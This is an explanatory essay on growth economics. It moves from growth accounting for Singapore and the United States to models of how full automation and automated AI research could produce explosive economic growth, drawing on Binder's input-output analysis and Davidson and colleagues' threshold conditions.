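Singapore greatly increased employment, investment and education within a generation. Krugman reports that between 1966 and 1990 the employed share of its population rose from 27% to 51%, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. In 1966 more than half of its workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two thirds had completed secondary school. Over the period, the economy grew by 8.5% a year and income per person by 6.6%.

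Increases in inputs could clearly explain much of the "miracle". On a rough calculation, the rise in employment alone would have increased output per person by a factor of 1.9, or 2.7% a year, if output per worker had stayed the same. By the Solow formula, the rise in the investment share would eventually increase output per worker by another factor of 1.9. Together they give a factor of 3.6, before any allowance for schooling, compared with an actual rise in income per person of about 4.6 times. The calculation overstates the contribution of investment, because the capital stock would not have fully adjusted by 1990.

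Krugman called Singapore's growth an economic twin of the Soviet Union's under Stalin. Soviet planners had moved millions of people from farms to cities, brought millions of women into paid work, expanded education and put an ever larger share of industrial output into new factories. The results impressed Western observers, and in 1957 the economist Calvin Hoover suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one by the early 1970s. But other economists applied growth accounting to the Soviet figures and found that the increase in inputs explained almost all of the growth. Efficiency had improved more slowly than in the West, and by some estimates had hardly improved at all, and these economists predicted a slowdown long before it became obvious.

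Krugman expected Singapore to slow down too, because its growth came from "one-time changes in behavior that cannot be repeated". The share of people employed was 51% and couldn't double again, and he thought an investment share of 70% would be ridiculous.

Krugman was drawing on the work of Alwyn Young, whose *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994) studied Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Output per person in these economies grew by 6% to 7% a year for 25 years, yet TFP grew no faster than it had in some rich and Latin American countries over similarly long periods. Investment rose to between two and four times its original share of output in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but not in Hong Kong.

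Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, challenged the figure for Singapore using prices instead of quantities. All of a country's output becomes income for someone, so if the same labour and capital produce more, wages or the return on capital must rise. TFP growth should therefore equal the average of growth in real wages and growth in the return on capital, weighted by labour's and capital's shares of income. Young's data showed Singapore's capital growing faster than its output while labour's share of income stayed fairly stable, which implies that the return on capital fell. Hsieh found that the return had stayed constant, which implied much faster TFP growth.

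Fernald and Neiman (2011) compare the two groups of estimates, which cover roughly 1970–1990. The Singapore figure in the third column comes from Young's later work.

| | Output growth per year | TFP growth, Young | TFP growth, Hsieh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8.1% | −0.5% | 1.8% |
| Taiwan | 8.8% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| South Korea | 9.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Hong Kong | 7.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Even with Hsieh's figure, TFP directly accounts for less than a quarter of Singapore's growth, and there is good reason to think his figure is too high. Singapore's government gave some firms cheap capital and tax breaks. Fernald and Neiman argue that Hsieh's measure of the return on capital reflects only the firms without these benefits, and so misses the growing subsidies to the favoured firms. Pure profits were also shrinking relative to capital, which lowered the return one would infer from Young's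 data. After allowing for both, they find that Singapore's technology got slightly worse, much as Young had estimated. Output in the favoured firms grew by nearly 10% a year for two decades without any improvement in technology.

*Growth Accounting for a Follower Economy in a World of Ideas* (Ho and Hoon, 2006) uses a different method and gives technology a larger role. It attributes 57.5% of Singapore's growth in output per worker between 1970 and 2002 to productivity, and nearly all of that to better access to ideas from the leading economies. That access came from better education, imported machinery and foreign investment. These are partly inputs as well, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as technology.

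Hong Kong's output per person grew about as fast as Singapore's between 1960 and 1996, at 5.8% a year against 5.6%, without the same rise in investment. In an earlier paper comparing the two cities, Young found that capital and labour had grown much faster in Singapore and that TFP had contributed far more to growth in Hong Kong.

Singapore's leaders postponed the limit by bringing in capital and workers from abroad. According to an article on Academia.sg, added inputs have accounted for 70% to 90% of the country's growth since the 2008 financial crisis, though official data are limited. A small country can do this for a long time, but the world as a whole cannot import workers.

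### Why American growth stayed steady

The United States also raised the shares of income it put into investment and research, but its growth did not accelerate. The average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 years in 1950 to 12.5 in 1993. The share of workers doing research in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain more than quadrupled over the same period, though it remained below 1%. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, estimated how much each change contributed to American growth. He assumed that a year of schooling raises a worker's output by 7%, in line with studies of wages, and he counted researchers in all five countries because ideas cross borders.

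The table compares his results with the rougher calculation that he published in 2021, in percentage points a year.

| | Output per hour, 1950–1993 | Output per person, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of researchers | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Growth of the workforce | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Workers in more suitable jobs | not estimated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | not relevant | 0.2 |
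| Capital and other changes | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

Schooling and the research share account for 80% of growth in the earlier calculation and 60% in the later one. Workforce growth is the only source in the table that could continue indefinitely. It contributes to growth because, at a given research share, a larger workforce includes more researchers.

These results change how to interpret the usual finding that TFP drives American growth. TFP did rise, probably mainly because of new technology, but much of that technology came from moving a growing share of people into research. Technological progress can therefore depend partly on reallocation, and that part lasts only as long as the reallocation continues.

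Jones argues that American growth, though it depended heavily on temporary causes, stayed steady because those causes kept rising steadily. The research share grew by about 3.6% a year, and average schooling rose by about a tenth of a year every year. Each increase raised growth temporarily, and as one effect faded the next began, so growth did not surge and then fade as it does in the tables for investment and research. He calls the result a constant growth path, which looks just like long-run growth until the shares stop rising.

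The same can happen with investment. If a country's investment share grew by 2% a year, the growth of output per worker would settle one percentage point above its long-run rate. A share that started at 15% would reach 100% after 95 years. For growth to keep accelerating, the country would have to raise its investment or research share by a larger percentage each year, so the share would reach 100% sooner.

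The steady growth rate is also evidence that ideas get harder to find. The number of researchers in the five countries rose about eightfold between 1950 and 1993. If ideas had stayed as easy to find and researchers as productive, technology should have been improving about eight times as fast by 1993.

The split between these causes is less certain than it looks in the table. It depends on how much a 1% increase in researchers eventually raises technology, which nobody can observe directly. Jones considered values from 0.05% to 0.33% in 2002, while Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, arrived at 0.38%. Across this range, a tenfold rise in the research share would eventually raise technology by anything from 12% to 140%. In 2021 Jones assumed one third of a percent and inferred that the research share had grown by 2% a year. His 0.7 points for research are therefore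 what remained after he subtracted everything else. He also describes his figure for workers in more suitable jobs as very uncertain. It draws on a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans.

Official counts of researchers have problems too. They leave out much of the work of designing consumer products and starting companies, and they may exaggerate the increase in research because it has become a more formal activity. But the main result holds even if the errors are large. Jones finds that if the research share grew only half as fast as the statistics show, research and schooling still explain 75% of growth. If a quarter of growth came from something outside his model, research and schooling still explain at least 60%.

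Once the shares stop rising, the model implies that growth in American living standards will gradually fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%. On Jones's middle assumptions, TFP growth takes about 26 years to get halfway to its long-run rate. The change may already have begun. American graduation rates from high school and college levelled off in the 1990s, and the number of researchers in the United States grew by 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018, down from 3.4% in the previous two decades. Research in China has made up for most of this slowdown, if a Chinese researcher adds as much to the world's knowledge as an American one.

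Still, the research share has far more room to rise than schooling does. If the share of the world's people doing research grew at the post-war rate of 3.6% a year, it would take about 180 years to reach 100%. New sources of growth can also replace old ones. Jones cites the historian Paul David's finding that much American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising investment rate. The investment rate eventually stopped rising, but growth did not slow, because schooling and research replaced it as sources of growth.

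## Full automation with today's technology

An investment boom fades today because the workforce does not grow along with the machines, so each new machine adds less than the last. The best case for an AI take-off driven by reallocation is one where machines can do all the work, including building more machines. New machines would then no longer add less than earlier ones, and investment alone could keep an economy growing very fast until land, energy or materials ran short.

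### When output depends only on capital

If machines can replace people in every task, labour drops out of the production function, capital's exponent α rises from about one third to 1, and the equation becomes

Y = AK

Doubling the machines now doubles output. Solow's equation for the capital stock becomes dK/dt = sAK − δK, and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

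g = sA − δ

If A is 0.5, $100 of machinery produces $50 of output a year. If people invest 40% of output (s) and 5% of the capital wears out each year (δ), growth is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year. It stays at 15% however many machines there are, as long as A, s and δ stay the same. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 35%.

Investing a larger share of output also raises the growth rate. With A at 0.5, growth is 30% when people invest 70% of output, and reaches its maximum of 45% when they invest everything. The table shows an economy approaching that maximum. People start by investing 20% of output, then keep their total consumption fixed and invest the rest.

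| Year | Output relative to start | Share of output invested | Growth at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 59% | 24% |
| 10 | 11 | 93% | 41% |
| 15 | 96 | 99% | 45% |
| 20 | 901 | 99.9% | 45% |

In the first ten years, growth speeds up only because the invested share is rising. This looks like the start of a growth explosion, but growth stops speeding up when that share gets close to 100%.

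Machines that do all human work would be a radically new technology, so an invention starts the process. After that, growth rises because people put a growing share of output into machines, even if no production method improves. Reallocation therefore determines how long the acceleration lasts.

### The fastest-growing mix of industries

The equation Y = AK treats all capital as interchangeable, but a hotel can't be used to make steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Damon Binder, replaces the single number A with detailed statistics on American industry. Binder is a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving and has a doctorate in physics. He also published a shorter version of the argument, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive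 cost, has arrived, that robots and computers have taken over every job, and that each industry otherwise keeps its existing methods.

The statistics are input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, making machinery takes steel, and generating electricity takes machinery. Binder uses American tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries, along with figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. From these he works out how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. If nobody consumes anything, the industries' output has three uses:

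x = Mx + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. M gives the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the worn-out equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment it needs per dollar of annual output. The last term, gBx, is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at rate g. With most mixes of industries, some goods would run short while others piled up. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the highest possible g, which only one mix of industries can sustain.

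If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the maximum growth rate would be 61% a year, compounded continuously. Output would grow 84% over twelve months and double every 1.1 years. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data, and most of the results were similar.

Automated labour would still require spending on robots and computers. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers by working around the clock. He also assumes that $425,000 of data-centre equipment can run enough AI to replace about 130 workers. These costs lower the maximum growth rate only slightly, from 0.61 a year with free labour to 0.56.

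In the shorter essay, Binder claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in his own table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* it lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 a year. A tenfold increase is also a mild test for computing costs, because Binder relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Replying to a reader, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects that they would soon fall.

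Heavy industry dominates the fastest-growing mix. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Together with vehicles, metal products and electronics, these industries make up about 10% of American output today and 62% in the fastest-growing mix. Robot factories account for only 1.4% of that mix and data centres for 0.5%.

### Getting there from today's economy

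The United States could not grow at the maximum rate as soon as AGI arrived, because it has plenty of shops and hospitals but few machine tools. Binder therefore also models the transition, using a coarser, 71-sector version of the tables. In this model, a planner decides at every moment which industries to expand, while people keep consuming as much as they do today.

The planner's ultimate goal hardly matters, because of the turnpike theorem, which the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow set out in 1958. A driver travelling between two distant villages usually saves time by detouring to the motorway. Similarly, a planner who wants to make as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of machinery, metals and construction, let it multiply, and switch to shoe factories only near the end.

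Binder tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and utilities expand more slowly than any other sector that matters for growth. Each cell in the table gives the years since full automation, then the average growth rate since the row above.

| Output of utilities | Free labour | Robots and computers at estimated cost | Same cost, factories running day and night |
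|---|---|---|---|
| Twice its start | 4.1 years (17%) | 4.3 years (16%) | 2.4 years (29%) |
| Four times | 5.8 years (41%) | 6.2 years (36%) | 3.8 years (50%) |
| Eight times | 7.2 years (50%) | 7.7 years (46%) | 4.9 years (63%) |
| Maximum rate | 57% a year | 53% a year | 71% a year |

As in the example with one kind of capital, growth accelerates while the economy's composition changes, then levels off. In the middle column, growth averages 16% a year during the first doubling, 36% during the second and 46% during the third, before settling at 53%. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States currently makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity takes years to double because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

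Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would speed this up by a few months at most. Most of them already produce things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is not useful as factory space.

### How much depends on the planner and on saving

The result does not depend heavily on having a planner run the American economy. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put 13% of GDP into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% of GDP, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated sector's own growth soon matters far more than the initial investment.

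Both calculations assume that the robots work from the first day and that people want to build them. Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to react and that early construction may be slow, though firms might also have begun shifting towards automation before AGI arrived. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum made the seemingly fair comment that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

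The assumption about consumption is harder to accept. If factories run day and night and people consume no more than they do now, the invested share of output passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Krugman thought an investment share of 70% would be ridiculous for Singapore. Such shares are easier to bear in Binder's model because nobody has to consume less than today, but people are unlikely to accept no increase in consumption while the economy grows eightfold.

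The first doubling does not require such extreme saving. If people invest half of output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. If they invest 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% barely helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

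It is less obvious why anyone would want so much output. A commenter on the series asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that economic or military arms races could absorb any amount of production. Binder also expects competition to keep investment high, since a country that consumed half its output would quickly fall behind one that reinvested everything. This is plausible for rival powers, but it is a claim about politics that can't be tested with input-output tables.

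### Delays, fuel and materials

Waiting two years for a factory is a serious handicap when the rest of the economy doubles in ten months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the effect in its third part with a one-sector example. Each dollar of machinery makes a dollars' worth of new machinery a year, which comes into use after a delay of τ years. Growth then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

If a is 0.8, growth is 0.8 a year without a delay but only 0.49 with a delay of one year. With the same delay, doubling the machines' productivity raises growth only to 0.75. The faster an economy could grow without such delays, the more they slow it.

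Binder thinks robots working day and night could build a factory in three to six months. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The table shows how the maximum annual growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* falls as Binder adds obstacles one at a time. The middle column allows for maintenance and other normal downtime.

| | Present working hours | Day and night, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
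|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computers added | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel added | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays added | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The last row assumes that people divide output between consumption and investment optimally over time, given one plausible set of preferences. A rate of 0.32 compounds to about 38% a year, which counts as explosive growth. At present working hours, the rate is 0.23, which compounds to 26% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth. The headline result therefore depends on both automation and running factories day and night.

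Metals are unlikely to change this much. Copper is one of the more worrying cases, because miners have worked through the richest ore, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper might take 3.3 times as much equipment as it does now. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder estimates that costlier metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year for the first few doublings.

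Energy is a bigger problem. Building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, and replacing the oil with coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, the maximum rate in the table's middle column would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, before accounting for delays and consumption. With nuclear power it would be 0.50. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is probably too high.

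If delays and consumption reduce that 0.45 in the same proportion as they reduce the 0.70 in the table, growth is about 0.2 a year, or 23% over twelve months. By this rough calculation, an economy limited to roughly today's technology might not grow explosively if it also gave up fossil fuels and let people consume more. It would still grow about ten times as fast as the United States does now.

Another reader suspected that chip factories would be the real bottleneck, since they are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could build more chip factories to make up for long construction times. But he said he had not examined the question in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his broad sectors.

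The case also depends on complete or nearly complete automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers, as long as displaced workers could do the remaining tasks. He also measures physical output instead of GDP, because prices would change drastically. If people spent most of their income on services that only humans can provide, GDP would grow far more slowly than steel production.

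### Better use of known methods

Today's production methods would be a poor choice for an automated economy, because firms selected them when labour was expensive and capital cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much faster growth could be if firms chose again from existing and past methods.

Automated firms would save by not needing offices, canteens or driver's cabs. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last thirty years is wasteful if the economy will soon be many times larger. They might even go back to old methods. A steel mill from 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage once robots made labour cheap. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate the American economy could reach if labour were free has more than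 halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with machinery.

With all these changes, his central estimate of the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The less speculative changes account for only part of the increase, and he is unsure how far engineers could cut the capital each product requires. He has also not recalculated the resource limits for the new methods.

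Those limits could cancel much of the gain. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the equipment and services that exist only for human workers and finds a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year, ignoring construction delays. If the economy then runs on electricity from today's solar panels, the rate drops to 0.48. Building a solar power industry takes as much electricity as that industry generates in 1.6 years, far longer than the equivalent time for steel or machine tools.

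Better technology could remove this bottleneck. Binder outlines a design for a thin plastic solar sheet that lasts only a year and takes very little energy to make. Power systems built with it could in theory double in ten days to a month. However, some of the components are not yet in large-scale production, and other industries might limit growth first. Growth that fast would also come from better technology, so it would not count as reallocation.

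### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar doubling time with a much shorter calculation. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so if all of this output could become new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but they lengthen this to about a year because a growing robot population would need new factories. They call their work a rough research note. Their main estimate is about one year, but an appendix concludes that early doublings might take a few years.

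Their scenario begins before robots are good enough to replace manual workers. AI first directs people in physical jobs, perhaps through cameras and headsets, which raises physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers who move into manual jobs. Any such gain would be a level effect, because the number of office workers and the productivity of human labor are both limited.

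The tenfold figure looks much too high. The threefold gain for firms assumes that AI could bring the average firm close to the very best. Binder's estimate is far lower. The plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the productivity differences between plants. The rest comes from things like location, pricing and errors in the data.

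Davidson and Hadshar agree that automation does not make growth accelerate indefinitely. If robot technology stays the same, the number of robots grows at a constant rate, and if robots become twice as easy to make, that rate doubles. They expect costs to fall as production grows, which would make each doubling quicker than the last.

Whether a take-off requires a change in how technology improves therefore depends on what counts as a take-off. Reallocation alone cannot keep growth accelerating, because the growth rate stops rising once the economy settles into its fastest-growing mix and people stop raising the share they invest. But it might be enough for growth of 30% a year or more once machines can do all the work, if energy is cheap and people invest heavily. At a constant rate of 0.32 a year, an economy would become ten times as large in just over seven years.

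## Technological progress that speeds up its own growth

An economy in which machines do all the work can grow very fast, but if its technology never changes, the growth rate eventually levels off. For the rate to keep rising, technology has to improve faster as it gets better. Economists analyse this with an equation in which people produce new technology, with research as the main input.

### The idea production function

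Jones proposed the usual form of this equation in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the amount it improves in a year, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses from duplication.

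The last factor, A^(1−β), covers the effect of existing technology on research. Past discoveries give researchers better tools, but they also leave harder problems, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The parameter β reflects the balance between these effects. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is above 1, the absolute amount also shrinks.

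Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With research effort fixed, each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). This lowers the growth rate by 88% for the American economy as a whole (β = 3.1) and by 13% for computer chips (β = 0.2).

Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n. The extra effort pushes g up at a rate of λn, while the growing difficulty pulls it down at a rate of βg. The two cancel when

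g = λn/β

The growth rate g rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above it. Raising n from 3% to 6% a year eventually doubles the growth rate of technology, which then stays constant. So if the research workforce grows exponentially, however fast, technology also grows exponentially, and its growth rate does not keep rising.

### When technology supplies the research effort

The result changes if better technology itself produces more research effort. Suppose R is proportional to A^θ, so that doubling technology multiplies research effort by 2^θ. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λθ−β), and it rises over time only if

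λθ > β

Technology now follows the equation for a Type II explosion, the kind that reaches infinity in finite time, with λθ − β as the exponent φ. The table compares cases on either side of the threshold, with technology initially growing at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year. Each cell gives the growth rate, then the level of technology relative to its starting level.

| Year | λθ − β = 0.2 | λθ − β = 0 | λθ − β = −0.2 |
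|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
| 1 | 125% (3.1) | 100% (2.7) | 83% (2.5) |
| 2.5 | 200% (32) | 100% (12) | 67% (7.6) |
| 4 | 500% (3,125) | 100% (55) | 56% (19) |
| 5 | no finite value | 100% (148) | 50% (32) |

Above the threshold, the growth rate doubles in 2.5 years and becomes infinite at year 5, while below it the rate takes five years to halve. In both cases, the rate changes by a factor of two for every 32-fold improvement in technology, but in the faster economy each such improvement takes less time than the last. After one year, the three economies still differ by less than a quarter.

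In rich countries today θ is close to zero for human researchers, since better technology no longer leads people to have more children.

Automating research would change what drives growth, because research labour would become an input that can be accumulated. AI researchers are programs running on chips, so software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many. Better chips have the same effect, and a richer economy can also buy more chips. If only software efficiency improves, doubling it doubles research effort, so θ is 1. In that case, if AI does all the research and λ is also 1, software progress accelerates when β for software is below 1 and slows when it is above 1.

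Full automation therefore does not guarantee acceleration. Ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve. Cunningham and colleagues make this point in response to the mathematician I. J. Good, who claimed in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

A feedback loop that fails the test can still make growth much faster. Suppose β for software is 1.5 and companies triple their computing power every year. If research effort consists of people and equipment that triple every year, software efficiency improves about 2.1-fold a year. If AI researchers running on the companies' chips do all the work, software improvements also increase the number of researchers, and efficiency improves ninefold a year. People living through this growth might well call it a take-off, but its rate stays constant once it has settled,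 and it would fade if companies stopped adding chips.

### Several kinds of research at once

AI does not depend on software research alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one kind of research speeds up the others. In their model, growth becomes explosive, in the sense of accelerating towards infinity, if

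f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one activity. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research (better chips), and A for research into all other technology. Each β is the difficulty parameter for one kind of research, and α is capital's share of income. The condition omits λ, which amounts to setting it to 1 or including its effect in β.

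AI labour, the total amount of work that AI systems can do, is roughly software efficiency times chip quality times the number of chips. To understand the condition, suppose AI labour rises by 1%.

In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, because AI does only a share f_S of the tasks. This eventually improves software by f_S/β_S percent. Hardware research works the same way and improves chips by f_H/β_H percent. Both improvements increase AI labour directly.

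The other two terms work through the economy's output, which pays for more chips. In production, the extra AI labour eventually increases output and the stock of capital by f_Y percent. In general research, it improves technology by f_A/β_A percent. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again, so the final gain is larger by a factor of 1/(1−α), or about 1.5.

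Adding the four terms gives the total increase in AI labour that the first 1% eventually causes. If the total is more than 1%, each round of improvement is larger than the last, and if it is less, the rounds get smaller and die out.

Davidson and colleagues set β_H at 0.2, β_S at about 1 and β_A at 3.1. The table shows how much each term adds to the left side of the condition with α set to one third.

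| Activity | β | If AI does every task | If AI does 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | none | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The first term can't exceed 1 because f_Y is a share of tasks and the term has no β to magnify it. Even if machines do all the work in production, doubling the machines only doubles output, so the growth rate is constant, as in the AK model. But automating even a little research would then push the economy past the threshold, because it is already exactly there.

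Automating all research outside software and hardware would not be enough by itself, because it adds only 0.48. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek's view that automating research alone might not raise growth dramatically. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already derived this last term for an economy with a single research sector, in which capital does part of the research, and found that growth explodes if the term exceeds 1. Korinek and Suh's 2024 model of the transition to AGI dealt mainly with how automation affects output and wages. It also covered automating productivity growth, which might benefit workers as well as owners of capital, but it did not treat software and chips as separate fields of research. The 2026 paper mainly adds that loops too weak to cause an explosion separately can cause one together.

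### Low thresholds and a six-year explosion

With these values, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of tasks in every activity. The threshold is 17% if AI works only in software and hardware research, and 20% if it works only in hardware research. Full automation everywhere would give a total of about 7.5, so AI has to do only one part in 7.5 of the tasks, or about 13%, to bring the total to 1.

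These figures are shares of tasks that AI takes over, not shares of researchers who use AI. The share of researchers using AI could be far higher while people still do most of the work that matters. Growth can also still be slow just above the threshold, where each round of improvement is barely larger than the last, so output might take a very long time to grow explosively.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how fast growth could take off, calibrating the model to recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other activity, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. The result still holds when they add bottlenecks to the model, if automation advances fast enough.

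The total for this scenario is about 1.32. Fully automated software research contributes 1, which is exactly the borderline, and the limited automation elsewhere adds 0.32. Over three quarters of that 0.32 comes from hardware research, so the total exceeds the borderline mainly because of the small amount of AI labour in chip research.

Infinite output is impossible, and even the mathematics produces it only if improvements feed back into research immediately. A company has to train, test and deploy a new AI model before that model can help build the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model of AI progress. Burtsev expresses the model's threshold, which is much like λθ > β, as a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for a disease. Progress amplifies itself if an improvement causes more than one equally large improvement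 in the next cycle.

A delay limits how fast this amplification can happen. If the reproduction number is R and a development cycle lasts τ years, an extra gain in capability can grow at a rate of at most about ln(R)/τ a year, however much research people and machines do within each cycle. For R = 1.32 and a six-month cycle, that is 0.56 a year, so the extra gain would double every 15 months at the fastest. Progress could still keep accelerating, but it would never become infinite on a particular date, because each generation builds only on work that the previous one has finished. The six years are better taken as a sign of how quickly growth could become extremely fast than as the date when it would literally become infinite.

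### How hard it is to improve chips

The low thresholds depend above all on β_H = 0.2, which Davidson and colleagues take from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). That study compared growth in research effort with growth in what the research achieved, across a range of industries, products and firms. In almost all of them, it took more and more effort to keep up the same rate of progress.

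In computer chips, keeping up the doubling of chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is a striking example of ideas getting harder to find, yet it produces the lowest β because chip density grew much faster than research effort. An 18-fold increase over roughly 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year, while doubling every two years is about 35% a year, both compounded continuously. If λ is 1 and both rates are steady, β is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.19.

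The table shows how the thresholds change with other values of β_H and β_S, keeping β_A at 3.1.

| β_H | β_S | All activities | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 50% | impossible |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 47% | impossible | impossible |

Doubling β_H raises the thresholds by at least 50%, while doubling β_S barely changes them. If chips and software were as hard to improve as technology in general, automating all the research on both would not be enough to make growth explosive. AI would also have to do much of the work elsewhere.

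The estimate of 0.2 may be too low because it counts human researchers but leaves out the help they get from computers. Chip designers have used computers for decades to lay out and check their circuits, and those computers improved as the chips did. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that such estimates can miss inputs such as better scientific equipment.

The size of the error depends on how much of the research computers were already doing. If they did a tenth of it throughout, the same historical record implies a β of 0.28 instead of 0.2. If they did a fifth, it implies 0.36. The threshold for automating hardware research alone would likewise rise to 28% or 36%. A higher threshold would help explain why decades of computer-aided chip design have not already made progress in chips explosive.

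The figure also comes from a period when density was doubling on schedule. If the same growth in research effort now produced only half as much progress, β_H would be about 0.4. Bloom and colleagues also did not choose their cases at random. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of artificial light but dropped it because so many kinds of research had contributed that they could not count the researchers. Chips may be atypical partly because the goal and the people working towards it are unusually easy to identify.

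Even so, β_H would have to be several times higher before hardware stopped mattering. At β_H = 1, the six-year scenario would still give a total of 1.12, though growth would presumably take off much more slowly.

### How hard it is to improve software

Davidson and colleagues take their value of about 1 for β_S from Erdil and colleagues, and it is less certain than the value for chips. Changing it has little effect on the thresholds for partial automation, but if AI does all software research, small changes determine whether software progress can accelerate without any contribution from chips.

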